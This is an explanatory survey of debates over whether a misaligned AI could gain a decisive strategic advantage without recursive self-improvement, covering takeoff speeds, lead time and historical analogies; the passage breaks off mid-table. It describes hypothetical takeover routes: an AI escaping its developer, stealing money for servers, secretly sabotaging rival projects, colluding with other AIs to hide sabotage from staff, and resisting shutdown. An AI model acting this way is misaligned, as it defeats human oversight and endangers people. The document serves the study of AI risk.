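# Could a Leap in General Intelligence, Without Recursive Self-Improvement, Let an AI Take Over?

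## The question and its terms

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence gains control over the world and people cannot take it back. The usual account of how this might happen dates back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. Early arguments for a sudden takeover relied on this loop, in which a system would improve itself repeatedly until nothing else on Earth could match it. In 2022, some people who had made those arguments said the loop was unnecessary, because an AI with sufficiently general intelligence could threaten the whole world without improving itself. Their critics answer that such an AI would be dangerous but would face many other AIs of similar strength.

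Suppose a company trains an AI on text, code and games, and the finished system can also master physics, biology and psychology to a very high level, though nobody trained it for any of them. It cannot redesign itself. Could this one system defeat all the governments, companies and rival AIs that would act to stop it, or would it be just one more dangerous actor in the world? This case adapts a guess about how AI will progress that Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022).

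The question assumes that the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, and that it would take control if it could. Whether training would produce such goals is a separate dispute. An AI could seek control without hating anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) explains that more resources, continued operation and greater freedom of action could be useful to a system whose final goal is something else. The paper adds that this does not mean every capable AI must seek power. That is a fair caution about what an AI would try to do, but the dispute here is about what it could achieve.

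### Decisive strategic advantage

The usual term for the winning position is a "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, quotes the definition as a "level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination".

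The amount of power needed to meet this definition varies. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The definition also compares the AI with all its opponents together, so an AI twice as strong as its nearest rival has no decisive advantage if three such rivals can join forces and stop it. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) paraphrases a common version of this idea, which holds that other projects will always be only slightly less powerful than the frontrunner and that coalitions will form to offset its lead. Whether they would form in time is disputed.

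*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) tightens Bostrom's wording by requiring the holder to have an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents. This is a severe test because it includes moves that a losing side might make in desperation, such as firing its surviving nuclear missiles.

The early Cold War shows how hard the concept is to apply. For some years after the Second World War, the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and the Soviet Union did not. Several American hawks argued for a preventive war before the Soviets caught up, but the idea never went beyond a strategy exercise. Whether the United States had a decisive strategic advantage depends partly on whether the definition includes willingness to use it. Bostrom treats having the advantage as separate from being willing to use it. *Evaluating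 Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a blog essay that discusses the episode, requires an actor to have both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while it continues to develop its own. The difference hardly matters for a misaligned AI, since its willingness is already assumed in the question.

### Self-improvement and generality

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI improves AI, and the improved AI makes the next improvement faster or larger. For example, an AI might find a better way to train models, and a model trained that way might find the next improvement in half the time. An intelligence explosion is the very rapid growth in capability that this loop might cause, such as a decade of AI progress in one year.

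Older accounts of the loop described one program editing its own code. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, instead describe 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at perhaps 100 times human pace, which together design the next generation without human help. The AI company Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), uses "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says it has not reached that point.

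Even specialists are unsure how much human help the definition allows. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) recalls a working group in October 2026 whose task was to list the conditions under which starting the process would make sense. Its members soon found that they had to settle what the process was, including whether it counts if people still carry out some of the steps while AI greatly speeds up the rest. Conitzer thinks AI development already seems to work this way. Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, while people still chose which problems to work on.

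"Without recursive self-improvement" here means that the AI's power over everyone else does not come from a self-improvement loop. Engineers may still have used earlier AIs to help build the system, since ruling that out would now exclude almost every new system.

If recursive self-improvement does not give an AI the power to take over, something else has to, and the usual candidate is a generality threshold, a supposed level of general intelligence past which a system handles many new domains that it was not trained for. The standard example is that humans went to the Moon and chimpanzees did not, although no human ancestor evolved for rocketry. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, say the main gross anatomical difference is that the human brain is three or four times larger, with no extra module for engineering.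 They compare this to a pile of uranium, where a smooth increase in one quantity produces a sudden change in the result. The reaction dies out if each neutron released leads on average to slightly less than one more, and runs away if it leads to slightly more than one, though the individual neutrons are the same in both cases.

They also concede that nobody knows where such thresholds lie for AI, or exactly what led humans to cross theirs. They list the self-improvement loop as one possible cause of a threshold, which is a reason to distinguish the two terms. In this dispute, a "generality threshold" means a jump that comes from breadth of ability alone.

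Soares uses "sharp left turn" for the moment when an AI's capabilities generalize far beyond its training but its alignment does not. For example, an AI might learn in hundreds of video games to let its operators remove it from play, then try to stop them from switching it off once it can act competently in the real world. An AI could in principle cross the generality threshold, which concerns only ability, and keep behaving well. The sharp left turn adds the claim that its good behavior fails at the same time. Soares says in a footnote that he does not mean recursive self-improvement, though the turn could happen that way.

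### Fast takeoff, slow takeoff and misaligned peers

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman. A fast takeoff lasts days to months. For example, an AI could match a good human scientist in March and outthink all of humanity combined by June. A slow takeoff takes years and transforms the world along the way, as companies, armies and laboratories reorganize around several generations of AI, each somewhat better than the last.

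Writers define fast and slow takeoff differently, and Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* collects about a dozen versions. Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration, with fast ones lasting minutes to days, moderate ones months or years, and slow ones decades or centuries. Much of what people now call slow would have been moderate under his definition. The AI researcher Paul Christiano used economic growth instead, and called takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year it takes more than two decades.

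A "slow" takeoff is therefore slow only compared with a "fast" one. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, a forum post, objects that the word confuses how smoothly AI improves with how soon takeoff begins. A takeoff could be smooth and begin next year, or sudden and begin in fifty years.

Takeoff speed is also distinct from self-improvement. Crossing a generality threshold could produce a fast takeoff without a self-improvement loop, and a slow takeoff can include one. In the slow takeoff that Ajeya Cotra describes in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, AI improves AI at an accelerating rate, but only as fast as machines can also take over the physical work of making chips and everything else that AI runs on.

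Critics of the single-AI story expect a misaligned peer, meaning an AI with goals its makers did not intend and power comparable to that of other AIs, firms or states. For example, an AI might escape from its developer, rent servers with stolen money and break into company networks, while security teams hunt it with AIs about as capable as it is. A peer can still be dangerous, as nuclear-armed states are to one another.

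### Capability, lead and conversion

Arguments about takeover often treat three claims as one: that the AI is very capable, that it is far ahead of every rival, and that it can use its ability to take control before anyone responds. Takeover by one system requires all three, but any of them can be true while the others are false.

Capability means what the AI can do, regardless of whether others can do it too. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, warns of a large gap between "better than human" and "arbitrarily capable", and that a misaligned AI could fall anywhere inside it. The imagined system that masters biology is ambiguous in the same way. Mastery might mean matching the skill of the world's best laboratory, or designing in an afternoon an organism that no laboratory could produce in a century. People who disagree about the case are sometimes assuming different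 levels of capability.

The useful measure of an AI project's lead is lead time, which is how long the project has an ability before a rival has it too. If one company can automate drug design in January and its nearest competitor can do so in July, the first company has a lead time of six months. If two companies finish equally capable AIs in the same month, neither is ahead, however capable the systems are. The size of the gap also matters. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a very advanced AI could plausibly be decisive against opponents who have only today's AI, but not against opponents whose AI is slightly behind it.

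Conversion is the step from ability to control. In *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (2026), Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, divides it into two steps. Superior AI must first yield a particular competitive advantage, and the holder then needs a way to turn that advantage into victory despite everything the adversary does. Lohn has states and companies in mind, but an AI that acts for itself faces the same two steps and can fail at either. Depending on the application, the effect of better AI may be decisive, substantial, negligible or even counterproductive, and shortages of things other than intelligence limit how often it is decisive. For example, an AI might know exactly how to build a new weapon but lack the factory, raw materials and eighteen undisturbed months needed to build it.

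Lead and conversion interact because both are partly matters of time. Let *C* be the time the AI needs to turn its ability into control, *L* its lead time, and *R* the time other parties need to notice and stop it. As a rough condition, one system can take over only if *C* is shorter than both *L* and *R*. With a six-month lead, an AI can finish a three-month plan before any rival has the same ability, but not a two-year plan. The three-month plan still fails if governments discover it and shut it down in the second month. The condition is only rough because early gains may outlast the lead that produced them. For example, an AI that has seized factories may keep them after its rivals catch up in intelligence. Cotra describes the same dependence in terms of technology, saying that if a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons, the leader can probably impose its will on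 everyone else. Most of the disagreement is about whether a lead in AI would become such a large lead in weapons.

Evidence for one claim is easily mistaken for evidence for the rest. Proving a hard theorem shows that an AI is capable, but it doesn't show how far behind the next AI is, or how long it would take to turn mathematical skill into command of an army. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe does not automatically support the whole path.

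### Two weaker outcomes

An AI can do catastrophic harm without gaining control. It might kill tens of millions of people with a pathogen before the survivors shut it down. Sotala calls the power to do damage on this scale, which he sets at ten million or more deaths, a major strategic advantage. An AI needs far less capability for this than for domination, and it may not need any lead over other AIs. Sotala observes that a person of ordinary intelligence could start a world war if they controlled a nuclear power's arsenal.

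Many AIs could also take over together. Carlsmith argues that the main danger is the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans, and that one AI or many could bring it about. One way is collusion, in which AI systems, including ones with different makers and goals, cooperate against human control. For instance, AIs that manage rival companies' data centers might agree to hide one another's sabotage from the staff. Even without collusion, people could hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take any of them back. Neither route requires a single AI to be ahead of the others. The AIs as a group have to outmatch people, so evidence that the leading systems are evenly matched counts against takeover by one of them but not against takeover by many.

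## How self-improvement was first meant to give one AI control, 2008 to 2014

The early argument that a single AI could take over was largely an explanation of why the leading systems would not stay evenly matched. Much of it came from a weeks-long blog debate in late 2008 between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute later published the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

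Yudkowsky used "foom" to mean a rise in capability that takes weeks or hours and leaves one AI far smarter than anything else around, able to quickly produce technology that humans would need decades to develop. He noted that most people who doubted this would happen doubted that it would be fast. Hanson was willing to believe that some future innovation would make the whole economy grow much faster, but he doubted that the rise would be local, happening inside one system while the rest of the world fell behind.

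Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that each help to improve the others. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson thought the nearest real attempt was Douglas Engelbart's. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including building better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but in the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed without displacing any competitors. Hanson argued that this happened because a useful tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

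Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed because his tools did little to help people make better tools. A computer mouse saves its user some effort, but the user's unchanged brain still has to do the hard thinking needed to design a better one. Engelbart's team also got nearly all its technology from outside. Yudkowsky calculated that if a group creates only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own methods speeds up its progress by 0.5%, which is easily too little to notice. To advance faster than the rest of the world, a group would need to produce most of what drives its progress itself and be able to improve those things.

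### Where a sudden gain could come from

Yudkowsky listed several ways in which steady effort can produce a sudden gain. In a cascade, one development leads to others of different kinds. Farming, for example, led to regular trade, which led to records of debts and so to writing. An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes many problems easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. A cycle feeds its output back in as input, in the same way each time. His example was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. Each fission caused only 1.0006 more on average, yet the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. He also included "magic", meaning improvements that people cannot foresee because only a smarter mind could find them.

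Recursion happens when an AI works on improving its own way of thinking. Suppose programmers ask an AI to invent a better method for storing and retrieving its memories. If it succeeds, it can adopt the new method and work on the next problem with a better memory. Yudkowsky thought history contained nothing quite like this. Evolution produced the human brain, and people used their brains to develop science and engineering, but they have not yet used science to redesign the brain. Even without such a redesign, human knowledge has grown at an accelerating rate.

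Yudkowsky compared the difference to reinvesting the interest on a bond. An investor who spends the interest has received a total of *y* = *mt* after *t* years, where *m* is the yearly payment. If the investor buys more bonds with the interest instead, growth depends on what has already accumulated. The equation becomes *dy/dt* = *my*, where *m* is now the rate of interest, and its solution is an exponential, *y* = *e*^(*mt*). An AI that improves itself would make the same kind of change to a process that was already accelerating. Yudkowsky used the equations to explain why he refused to extend past trends into the future. He did not believe that anyone could predict an AI's progress by solving them.

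Yudkowsky used two programs to show that recursion does not guarantee an explosion. An optimizing compiler makes other programs run faster, and a programmer can run it on itself. In his example, the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster, which lets it find a few more savings in the same time. Later passes raise the total gain to 24%, then 24.8%, but never past 25%. EURISKO, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, could revise its own rules of thumb and even the rules by which it revised them. It became champion at the war game Traveller without having played a person beforehand, but then ran out of useful changes. Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI should either stall, as these programs did, or explode. For its progress to continue at a pace people could follow, the returns to each improvement would have to shrink at almost exactly the right rate.

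His evidence that they would not shrink in that way came from evolution. The steps from ape to human do not seem to have taken longer and longer, or to have required a vastly larger brain. This is a single case, from a process very unlike engineering, and it stops at the human level. Yudkowsky himself acknowledged that a sixfold increase in processing power might not be enough to get from human to superhuman.

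The step from apes to humans also appeared in 2008 as an argument that did not involve self-improvement. Yudkowsky wrote that human intelligence was a break with the past, although no human had ever rewritten a brain. He said the gap between chimpanzees and humans "lightly suggests" a critical threshold, at which a few final changes turn a passable design into an extremely powerful one. He put this mildly because the two lines separated millions of years ago, long enough for many complex changes to add up, and because what was true of evolved brains might not be true of programmed AIs. He said that relying entirely on the threshold would have made a simpler story, but that the same history fits more than one explanation.

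He mentioned another sudden gain that requires no redesign. An AI that broke into poorly defended computers might be running on 5,000 times as much hardware five minutes later, whereas hominid brains took about five million years to grow fivefold. But he still considered recursion the "sharpest break with the past". When Soares dropped self-improvement from the argument in 2022, the possibility of a sudden gain without redesign, which had been only lightly suggested, became a main premise.

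### Why Hanson expected the gains to spread

An intelligence explosion gives one AI control only if the gains stay with that AI. Yudkowsky expected them to, because AIs of different designs would find it hard to exchange what they had learned. Even two AIs running the same code would each form their own internal concept of an apple when they first saw one, and their thoughts would then in effect be in different languages. Improvements to the code would be just as hard to share between different designs. He pointed out that AI programmers in 2008 could sometimes get raw data from others, but did not buy another program's learned content and plug it into their own. His argument depended on AI projects having incompatible designs, which describes the field less well now that most leading language models are versions of one design, the transformer.

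Hanson saw no reason why AI should be so different from the rest of the economy, where firms sell many of their improvements and rivals copy many of the others. He listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead. The gap tends to be large if quality depends on a few crucial choices, and small if it depends on many minor ones, if firms need inputs from one another, or if information leaks.

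He also answered the comparison with apes. Chimpanzees could not copy the changes that improved human brains, because useful genes hardly ever cross between species, so those changes could spread only as humans did. Human inventions have also spread by imitation, which has limited the gains of the first people to have them. This is a good reply because it explains why the ape-to-human step was so one-sided without supposing that every large step in intelligence must be. An AI that surpassed people as people surpassed chimpanzees might still face other AIs that could buy its products or steal its code.

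Hanson's other objection was that no project is self-sufficient. In a 1999 essay that he quoted during the debate, he complained that futurists keep imagining space colonies, factories and AIs that need almost nothing from outside, although real wealth comes from a worldwide division of labor. In 2010 he compared minds to cities. Nobody worries, he argued, that a team will discover a deep theory of cities, build a perfect one and use the profits to conquer the world, because cities work well by getting many details right. If minds work the same way, as he thought, each discovery would improve only a small part of the whole, and no single one would put a project far ahead.

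Neither man thought every technology would arrive the same way. Hanson granted that brain emulation, or copying a human mind into a computer, might arrive abruptly. If one group made the last breakthrough when the necessary computers cost far less than a human wage, it could become enormously rich, and it might turn its wealth into military power if it believed it was in a total war. Yudkowsky granted that nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, might arrive smoothly. One country's machines might make 99% of their own parts while another's made 90%, and the country behind would still have its nuclear missiles. He thought AI was different because, even if projects shared everything they knew up to a certain day, the next discovery would still give one of them the option of taking over.

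They also disagreed about how an AI would get from intelligence to control. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that ordered custom proteins over the internet, with delivery in 72 hours, and used them to start its own molecular manufacturing. Hanson replied that this assumed extreme intelligence, because a week-old AI that had done nothing visible except order a few proteins by mail would have to know how to build an industry more powerful than the rest of the world. Yudkowsky did assume something like this, and he used recursive self-improvement to explain how an AI could get so far so soon.

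Even if Hanson was right about trade, humans might not benefit from it. Yudkowsky compared humans in an economy of fast, upgradable minds to a country that no one can invest in and that cannot adopt new technology. AIs that traded improvements with one another could reach a compromise that left humanity out.

### Bostrom on takeoff speed and lags

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) framed the question in terms of how long a takeoff lasts and how far apart the competitors are. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his chapter on takeoff, lists the stages. Some time after an AI reaches human level, it reaches a "crossover", when the self-improvement loop takes hold and most of its further improvement comes from its own work. Later, that single system becomes as capable as all of human civilization, and after that it becomes strongly superintelligent.

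His fifth chapter asks whether one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage on the way. According to Katja Grace's summary in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), his answer is that it will if its lead in capability over other projects is big enough. A faster takeoff widens that lead, which also depends on how quickly ideas spread, whether anyone regulates the winner or seizes its gains, and how easily a project that is far ahead can stay there.

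Bostrom looked at earlier technology races, including those for nuclear weapons and in space, to estimate how large the lags might be. In some, the leader was a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. The atomic bomb is towards the long end. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates the start of the American monopoly to the Trinity test on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb just over four years later, on 29 August 1949. In the discussion under her summary, Grace observed that even if the United States could have dominated the world in those years, it was already a large part of that world. A small group inside the bomb project would have found world domination much harder.

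How much a lag between projects matters depends on how fast the takeoff is. If AI goes from human level to superintelligence in a week, a project six months behind will not have started that transition when the leader finishes it. If the transition takes thirty years, six months hardly matters, and many projects will be at similar stages throughout. If it takes several months or a few years, either outcome is possible.

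Bostrom added that a rival might begin its takeoff before the leader had finished and still end up far behind, because accelerating growth widens the gap. Suppose an AI's capability first doubles in twelve weeks, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. A rival on the same path but two weeks behind is only slightly weaker when the leader completes its first doubling. By the time the leader has completed six, the rival has completed three.

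Governments might intervene before then. Bostrom thought that states expecting an intelligence explosion would want to monitor AI projects or take control of them. They could easily watch a very large project, but one that was small and secret from the start would be hard to trace. States might also fail to notice the danger if companies and academics resisted the idea that their research was dangerous.

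In a reply included in Grace's post, Paul Christiano argued that a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless its advantage is large enough to make up for its size. He also argued that such a group usually sells or leases its technology. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. Even then, he added in the discussion, it would have only a modest share of world output, and with a 1,000-fold gain it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He thought a jump of this size was conceivable but unlikely. Kokotajlo, paraphrasing people who cite Christiano, says they instead expect something like the Industrial Revolution, in which many competitors grew continuously and traded or stole one another's technology.

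One reader objected that an AI would not have to outproduce the world if it could overpower the armies that mattered, or steal what others made. Christiano answered that the AI would then have to be better at theft than everyone else, and that war takes large investments in people and equipment. He thought others were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to get away with stealing theirs. But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. They disagreed mainly about whether such a change would happen.

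Grace raised a difficulty that applies at any takeoff speed. All the copies of an AI program together might be more capable than the rest of humanity and still not have a decisive strategic advantage, because different people control them and use them for different purposes. She noted that most new technologies end up divided this way.

### What the loop contributed

In this argument, self-improvement would raise the AI far above human ability, so programmers would only have to build a system good enough at AI research to continue the work alone. It would also turn a small lead over other projects into a huge one. Both would happen too quickly for rivals to copy the system or for governments to shut it down.

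A little arithmetic shows how much a small lead gains from the loop. It is only an illustration, because power is not one number. An AI could be far ahead in biology, slightly ahead in breaking codes and behind in tanks. But suppose that a single number could measure it, and that two projects grow along the same curve, with their power doubling in every period *d*. The rival is behind by the lead time *L*, so the leader has always completed *L/d* more doublings. Let *J* be any further advantage that the leader has from a sudden jump, such as crossing a generality threshold, which the rival has not yet made. If there is no jump, *J* is 1. Then:

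leader's power ÷ rival's power = *J* × 2^(*L*/*d*)

With no jump and a lead of three months, the ratio depends entirely on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Doublings in three months | Leader's power ÷ rival's power |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.25 | about 1.2 |
| Three months | 1 | 2 |
| One month | 3 | 8 |
| One week | 13 | about 8,000 |

The leader is three months ahead in every row. If power doubles once a year, two rivals together are easily more powerful than the leader. If power doubles every week, it would take about 8,000 rivals to match the leader.

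Yudkowsky's own examples were more extreme. In one, the first team to produce working emulations of human researchers is one day ahead of its competitors. The emulations run at 10,000 times human speed, so they get about a year of working time in an hour, which they use to make themselves ten times faster. In the next hour they do it again. At that pace, speed doubles about every eighteen minutes, and a team one hour ahead is ten times faster than its rival. He said he did not really believe in the scenario. He wanted to show that a race becomes less stable as the competitors need less from outside and can use each improvement immediately.

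In the same terms, Hanson's objection is that copying and trade keep *L* short. If rivals obtain every improvement within a day, a leader whose power doubles every week is only about 10% ahead of them. The formula also assumes that each project grows through its own work. If a project gets most of what it uses from the rest of the world, as in Engelbart's case, it cannot grow much faster than its suppliers do.

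If power doubles once a year without the loop, a three-month lead makes the leader 1.2 times as powerful as its rival. To produce the same ratio as weekly doubling, the jump, *J*, would have to multiply the leader's power by nearly 7,000. People who think a jump could be that large usually point to the step from chimpanzees to humans.

A jump also gives a less durable advantage. With weekly doubling, the ratio stays at about 8,000 for as long as both projects keep growing at that rate, because the rival never makes up the three months. An advantage from a jump lasts only until the rival makes the same jump, and then the ratio falls back to 1.2. The American atomic monopoly ended this way in August 1949. An AI three months ahead without a loop therefore has three months to turn its advantage into something more lasting.

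## Attempts to reach takeover without a fast takeoff, 2018 to 2021

Between 2018 and 2021, several writers asked how much danger would remain if no AI could get far ahead of the others by improving itself. Christiano thought gradual progress would leave the leading AI facing rivals almost as strong as itself. Sotala and Kokotajlo each looked for ways an AI could still do enormous damage, or even take over.

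### Christiano's case for gradual progress

Christiano set out his view in a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, where he defined slow takeoff as a four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the essay as reviving some of Hanson's arguments and adding new ones.

That definition allows for very rapid change. A reply in the forum discussion *a slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a case in which AIs can do any job that people can, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output is 1 and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI output reaches 1, because the total then goes from 2 to 4. Four years earlier, AI output was about 1/80, so the total was barely above 1. The total almost doubled over those four years, and a little growth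 in human output would complete the doubling, so the takeoff just counts as slow. By the same arithmetic, if AI output grew tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI output was only 1/8. No four-year doubling would have come first, so the takeoff would be fast.

Christiano's main argument, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) quote and dispute at length, is that somebody will build a slightly worse AI before anybody builds an incredibly powerful one. Suppose a team can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, another team could probably have raised half as much, trained a slightly weaker AI that still transformed the world, and made enormous profits in the meantime. If the AIs were used for weapons, the team that spent the money earlier would have a large military advantage and could use it to take the later team's property.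 The most dangerous AI would therefore appear in a world that already had AIs nearly as good.

The step from chimpanzees to humans seems to count against steady progress, since no slightly less capable species went to the Moon before humans did. Christiano answered that evolution selects for survival and reproduction, not usefulness, and that an ability can change abruptly when it is not being selected for. Engineers do select for usefulness, so he expected the usefulness of AI to improve more steadily. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a later reply, calls this the "changing selection pressures" argument and describes it as influential but regrettably little discussed.

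He applied the same reasoning to what he called a universality threshold, which is close to the generality threshold in this dispute. If general intelligence is very useful, designers will try to get it as early as possible, even if the system is slow or expensive. The first AI to cross the threshold would then be weaker than a person, and people would improve it afterwards. In the imagined case, the company would first have a system that learned biology slowly and badly, and rivals would have time to build their own before any system learned it well.

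Christiano's argument against a fast takeoff assumes that designers could get generality early by giving up something else. If generality instead requires a discovery that nobody has made, no amount of money will buy a weak version. Christiano thought such a "secret sauce" was unlikely, because key insights had contributed relatively little to earlier applications of AI. He likewise expected AIs that were mediocre at self-improvement to come before any that were great at it. He therefore allowed for both a threshold in generality and a self-improvement loop, but denied that either would give one project a large, sudden lead. According to Astral Codex Ten, he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

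### Sotala's crucial capabilities

Sotala thought an AI could take over with less intelligence than the usual argument assumes. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, he pointed out that people worry about superintelligence because it would, by assumption, have whatever abilities a takeover requires. An AI with those abilities would be just as dangerous even if it were mediocre at everything else. He called these abilities crucial capabilities, and concentrated on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare.

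An AI could have one of these capabilities without crossing a generality threshold or improving itself. For example, a system that can design a pathogen may be very bad at physics. Sotala recognized that the skill needed for a devastating biological attack depends on how good the world's biological defenses are. Defenders with a comparable AI could raise the level of skill required.

Sotala also had reasons for studying a major strategic advantage instead of a decisive one. An AI that destroyed civilization and itself in the same attack would cause a catastrophe without ever dominating the world, so it would not meet Bostrom's definition. An AI might also attack before it was strong enough to win. If two AIs could each gain a decisive advantage by preparing for long enough, the longer one waits, the more likely the other is to move first. An AI that expects its chances to get worse may therefore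 act on a slim chance now. It might be trying only to get free of its makers and defend itself against stronger AIs, rather than to take over. A failed attempt could still kill hundreds of millions of people, and the turmoil afterwards could make it harder for institutions to deal with the next AI.

Christiano expected competition to keep any one AI from getting far ahead. Sotala argued that competition also gives a weak AI a reason to attack early. Both could be right, because an AI might attack without being far enough ahead to win.

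One of Sotala's scenarios ends with a single AI in a decisive position without an intelligence explosion. Google begins to follow the advice of a strategic AI and becomes so powerful that society can no longer stop it. Meanwhile, the AI has written code that people find hard to understand, and this code detects other AI projects and subtly sabotages them. The AI never escapes and officially only gives advice. Because it gains its lead by holding others back, it does not need to improve faster than they could have without the sabotage. Sotala offered this as an illustration, and it works only if nobody discovers the sabotage in time. He had also observed in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) that gradual and sudden routes can combine, since an AI that had slowly acquired a great deal of power might then find a way to become far more powerful.

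### Kokotajlo's argument from a faster world

In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that one project might gain a decisive strategic advantage even if Christiano was right about takeoff. He assumed for the sake of argument that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

He started with past military technology. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and were soon obsolete themselves. He thought that if all of Germany in 1939 had been sent back to 1910, it would probably have defeated the rest of the world. He concluded that at several points since the Industrial Revolution, a lead of about thirty years would have been decisive, although no country ever got that far ahead.

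If progress becomes 10 times faster, thirty years' worth of change takes three years, and if it becomes 100 times faster, less than four months. Kokotajlo thought leads of four months to three years were fairly common among technology projects, so the question was whether a project could keep such a lead while progress sped up.

Kokotajlo thought one project could gain a decisive advantage even without a fast takeoff. A leading project can use everything that others publish as well as its own secrets, so it does not have to invent more than the rest of the world combined. Spying and leaks depend on people and institutions, which he expected to speed up much less than research. Even with spies inside the American atomic bomb project, the Soviet Union had stayed four years behind. The project would not have to sell its secrets to survive either, since investors and parent companies had already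 supported AI laboratories through years of losses. Kokotajlo put the chance that a slower takeoff would give one project or AI a decisive advantage at 30% or more.

Christiano replied that companies also gain access to one another's private inventions through trade. A project that sold nothing would have less money for computers and other people's technology, and in an economy growing that fast it would soon fall behind. He agreed that a major state could pull ahead and win a war easily. Another reader objected that the thirty-year figure came from great powers. A project with a budget of a billion dollars a year, the reader said, has about a hundred-thousandth of the world's income and would have to double about seventeen times to match the world's total. Kokotajlo did not think income was a good measure of how close a group is to taking over.

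A few months later he found a different mistake, which he thought his critics had missed. He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. If a project has 300 ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals find 100 new ideas a year, the project is three years ahead. If research becomes ten times faster, the rivals can find the same 300 ideas in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the project would need 3,000 secret ideas.

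In his later review of the argument, Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway. If one enters three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows, but the first car stays three seconds ahead. This represents the case where every project relies on its own discoveries. If 90% of the leader's new ideas instead come from public research, it is as if a strong wind provided most of the acceleration for both cars, and the lead in seconds shrinks dramatically.

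The correction removes most of the benefit Kokotajlo had expected from a faster world. If progress speeds up tenfold and most of it is public, a project needs only a tenth of the lead it needed before, but its actual lead also shrinks to about a tenth. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead during the twentieth century. He still believed that a lead of months or a few years would probably be decisive in such a world, and that projects often have leads of that size today, but he withdrew the claim that the leader would have a good chance of keeping such a lead. The lead arithmetic for the 2008 argument also assumes that the lead stays fixed while the doubling time shrinks.

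Kokotajlo's argument requires the whole world's research to become 10 to 100 times faster, but it does not require a generality threshold. The most likely cause of such a speedup is AI that helps improve AI. This feedback loop would run through the whole economy, so the winning AI would not have to improve itself, but the scenario is still far from one without recursive self-improvement.

By the time of the review, he had also become more interested in how small groups gain control of large ones. He imagined a company's own AIs taking it over, and the company then taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", all aided by technology. He thought it would probably be enough if 30% of the relevant research was happening inside that company when the takeoff began.

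### The conquistadors

Kokotajlo took his historical examples in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) from the early sixteenth century. He later said he was answering people who thought an AI would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over the world. Their reasoning, which he called "the China argument", was that China is far more capable than any individual human and still cannot take over the world, so an AI would have to be far more capable than any human too.

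| Commander | Campaign | His own force | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | Aztec Empire, 1519–1521 | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons on landing | An empire of several million people, with over 200,000 in its capital |
| Francisco Pizarro | Inca Empire, from 1532 | 168 soldiers | An empire much larger than the Aztec one |
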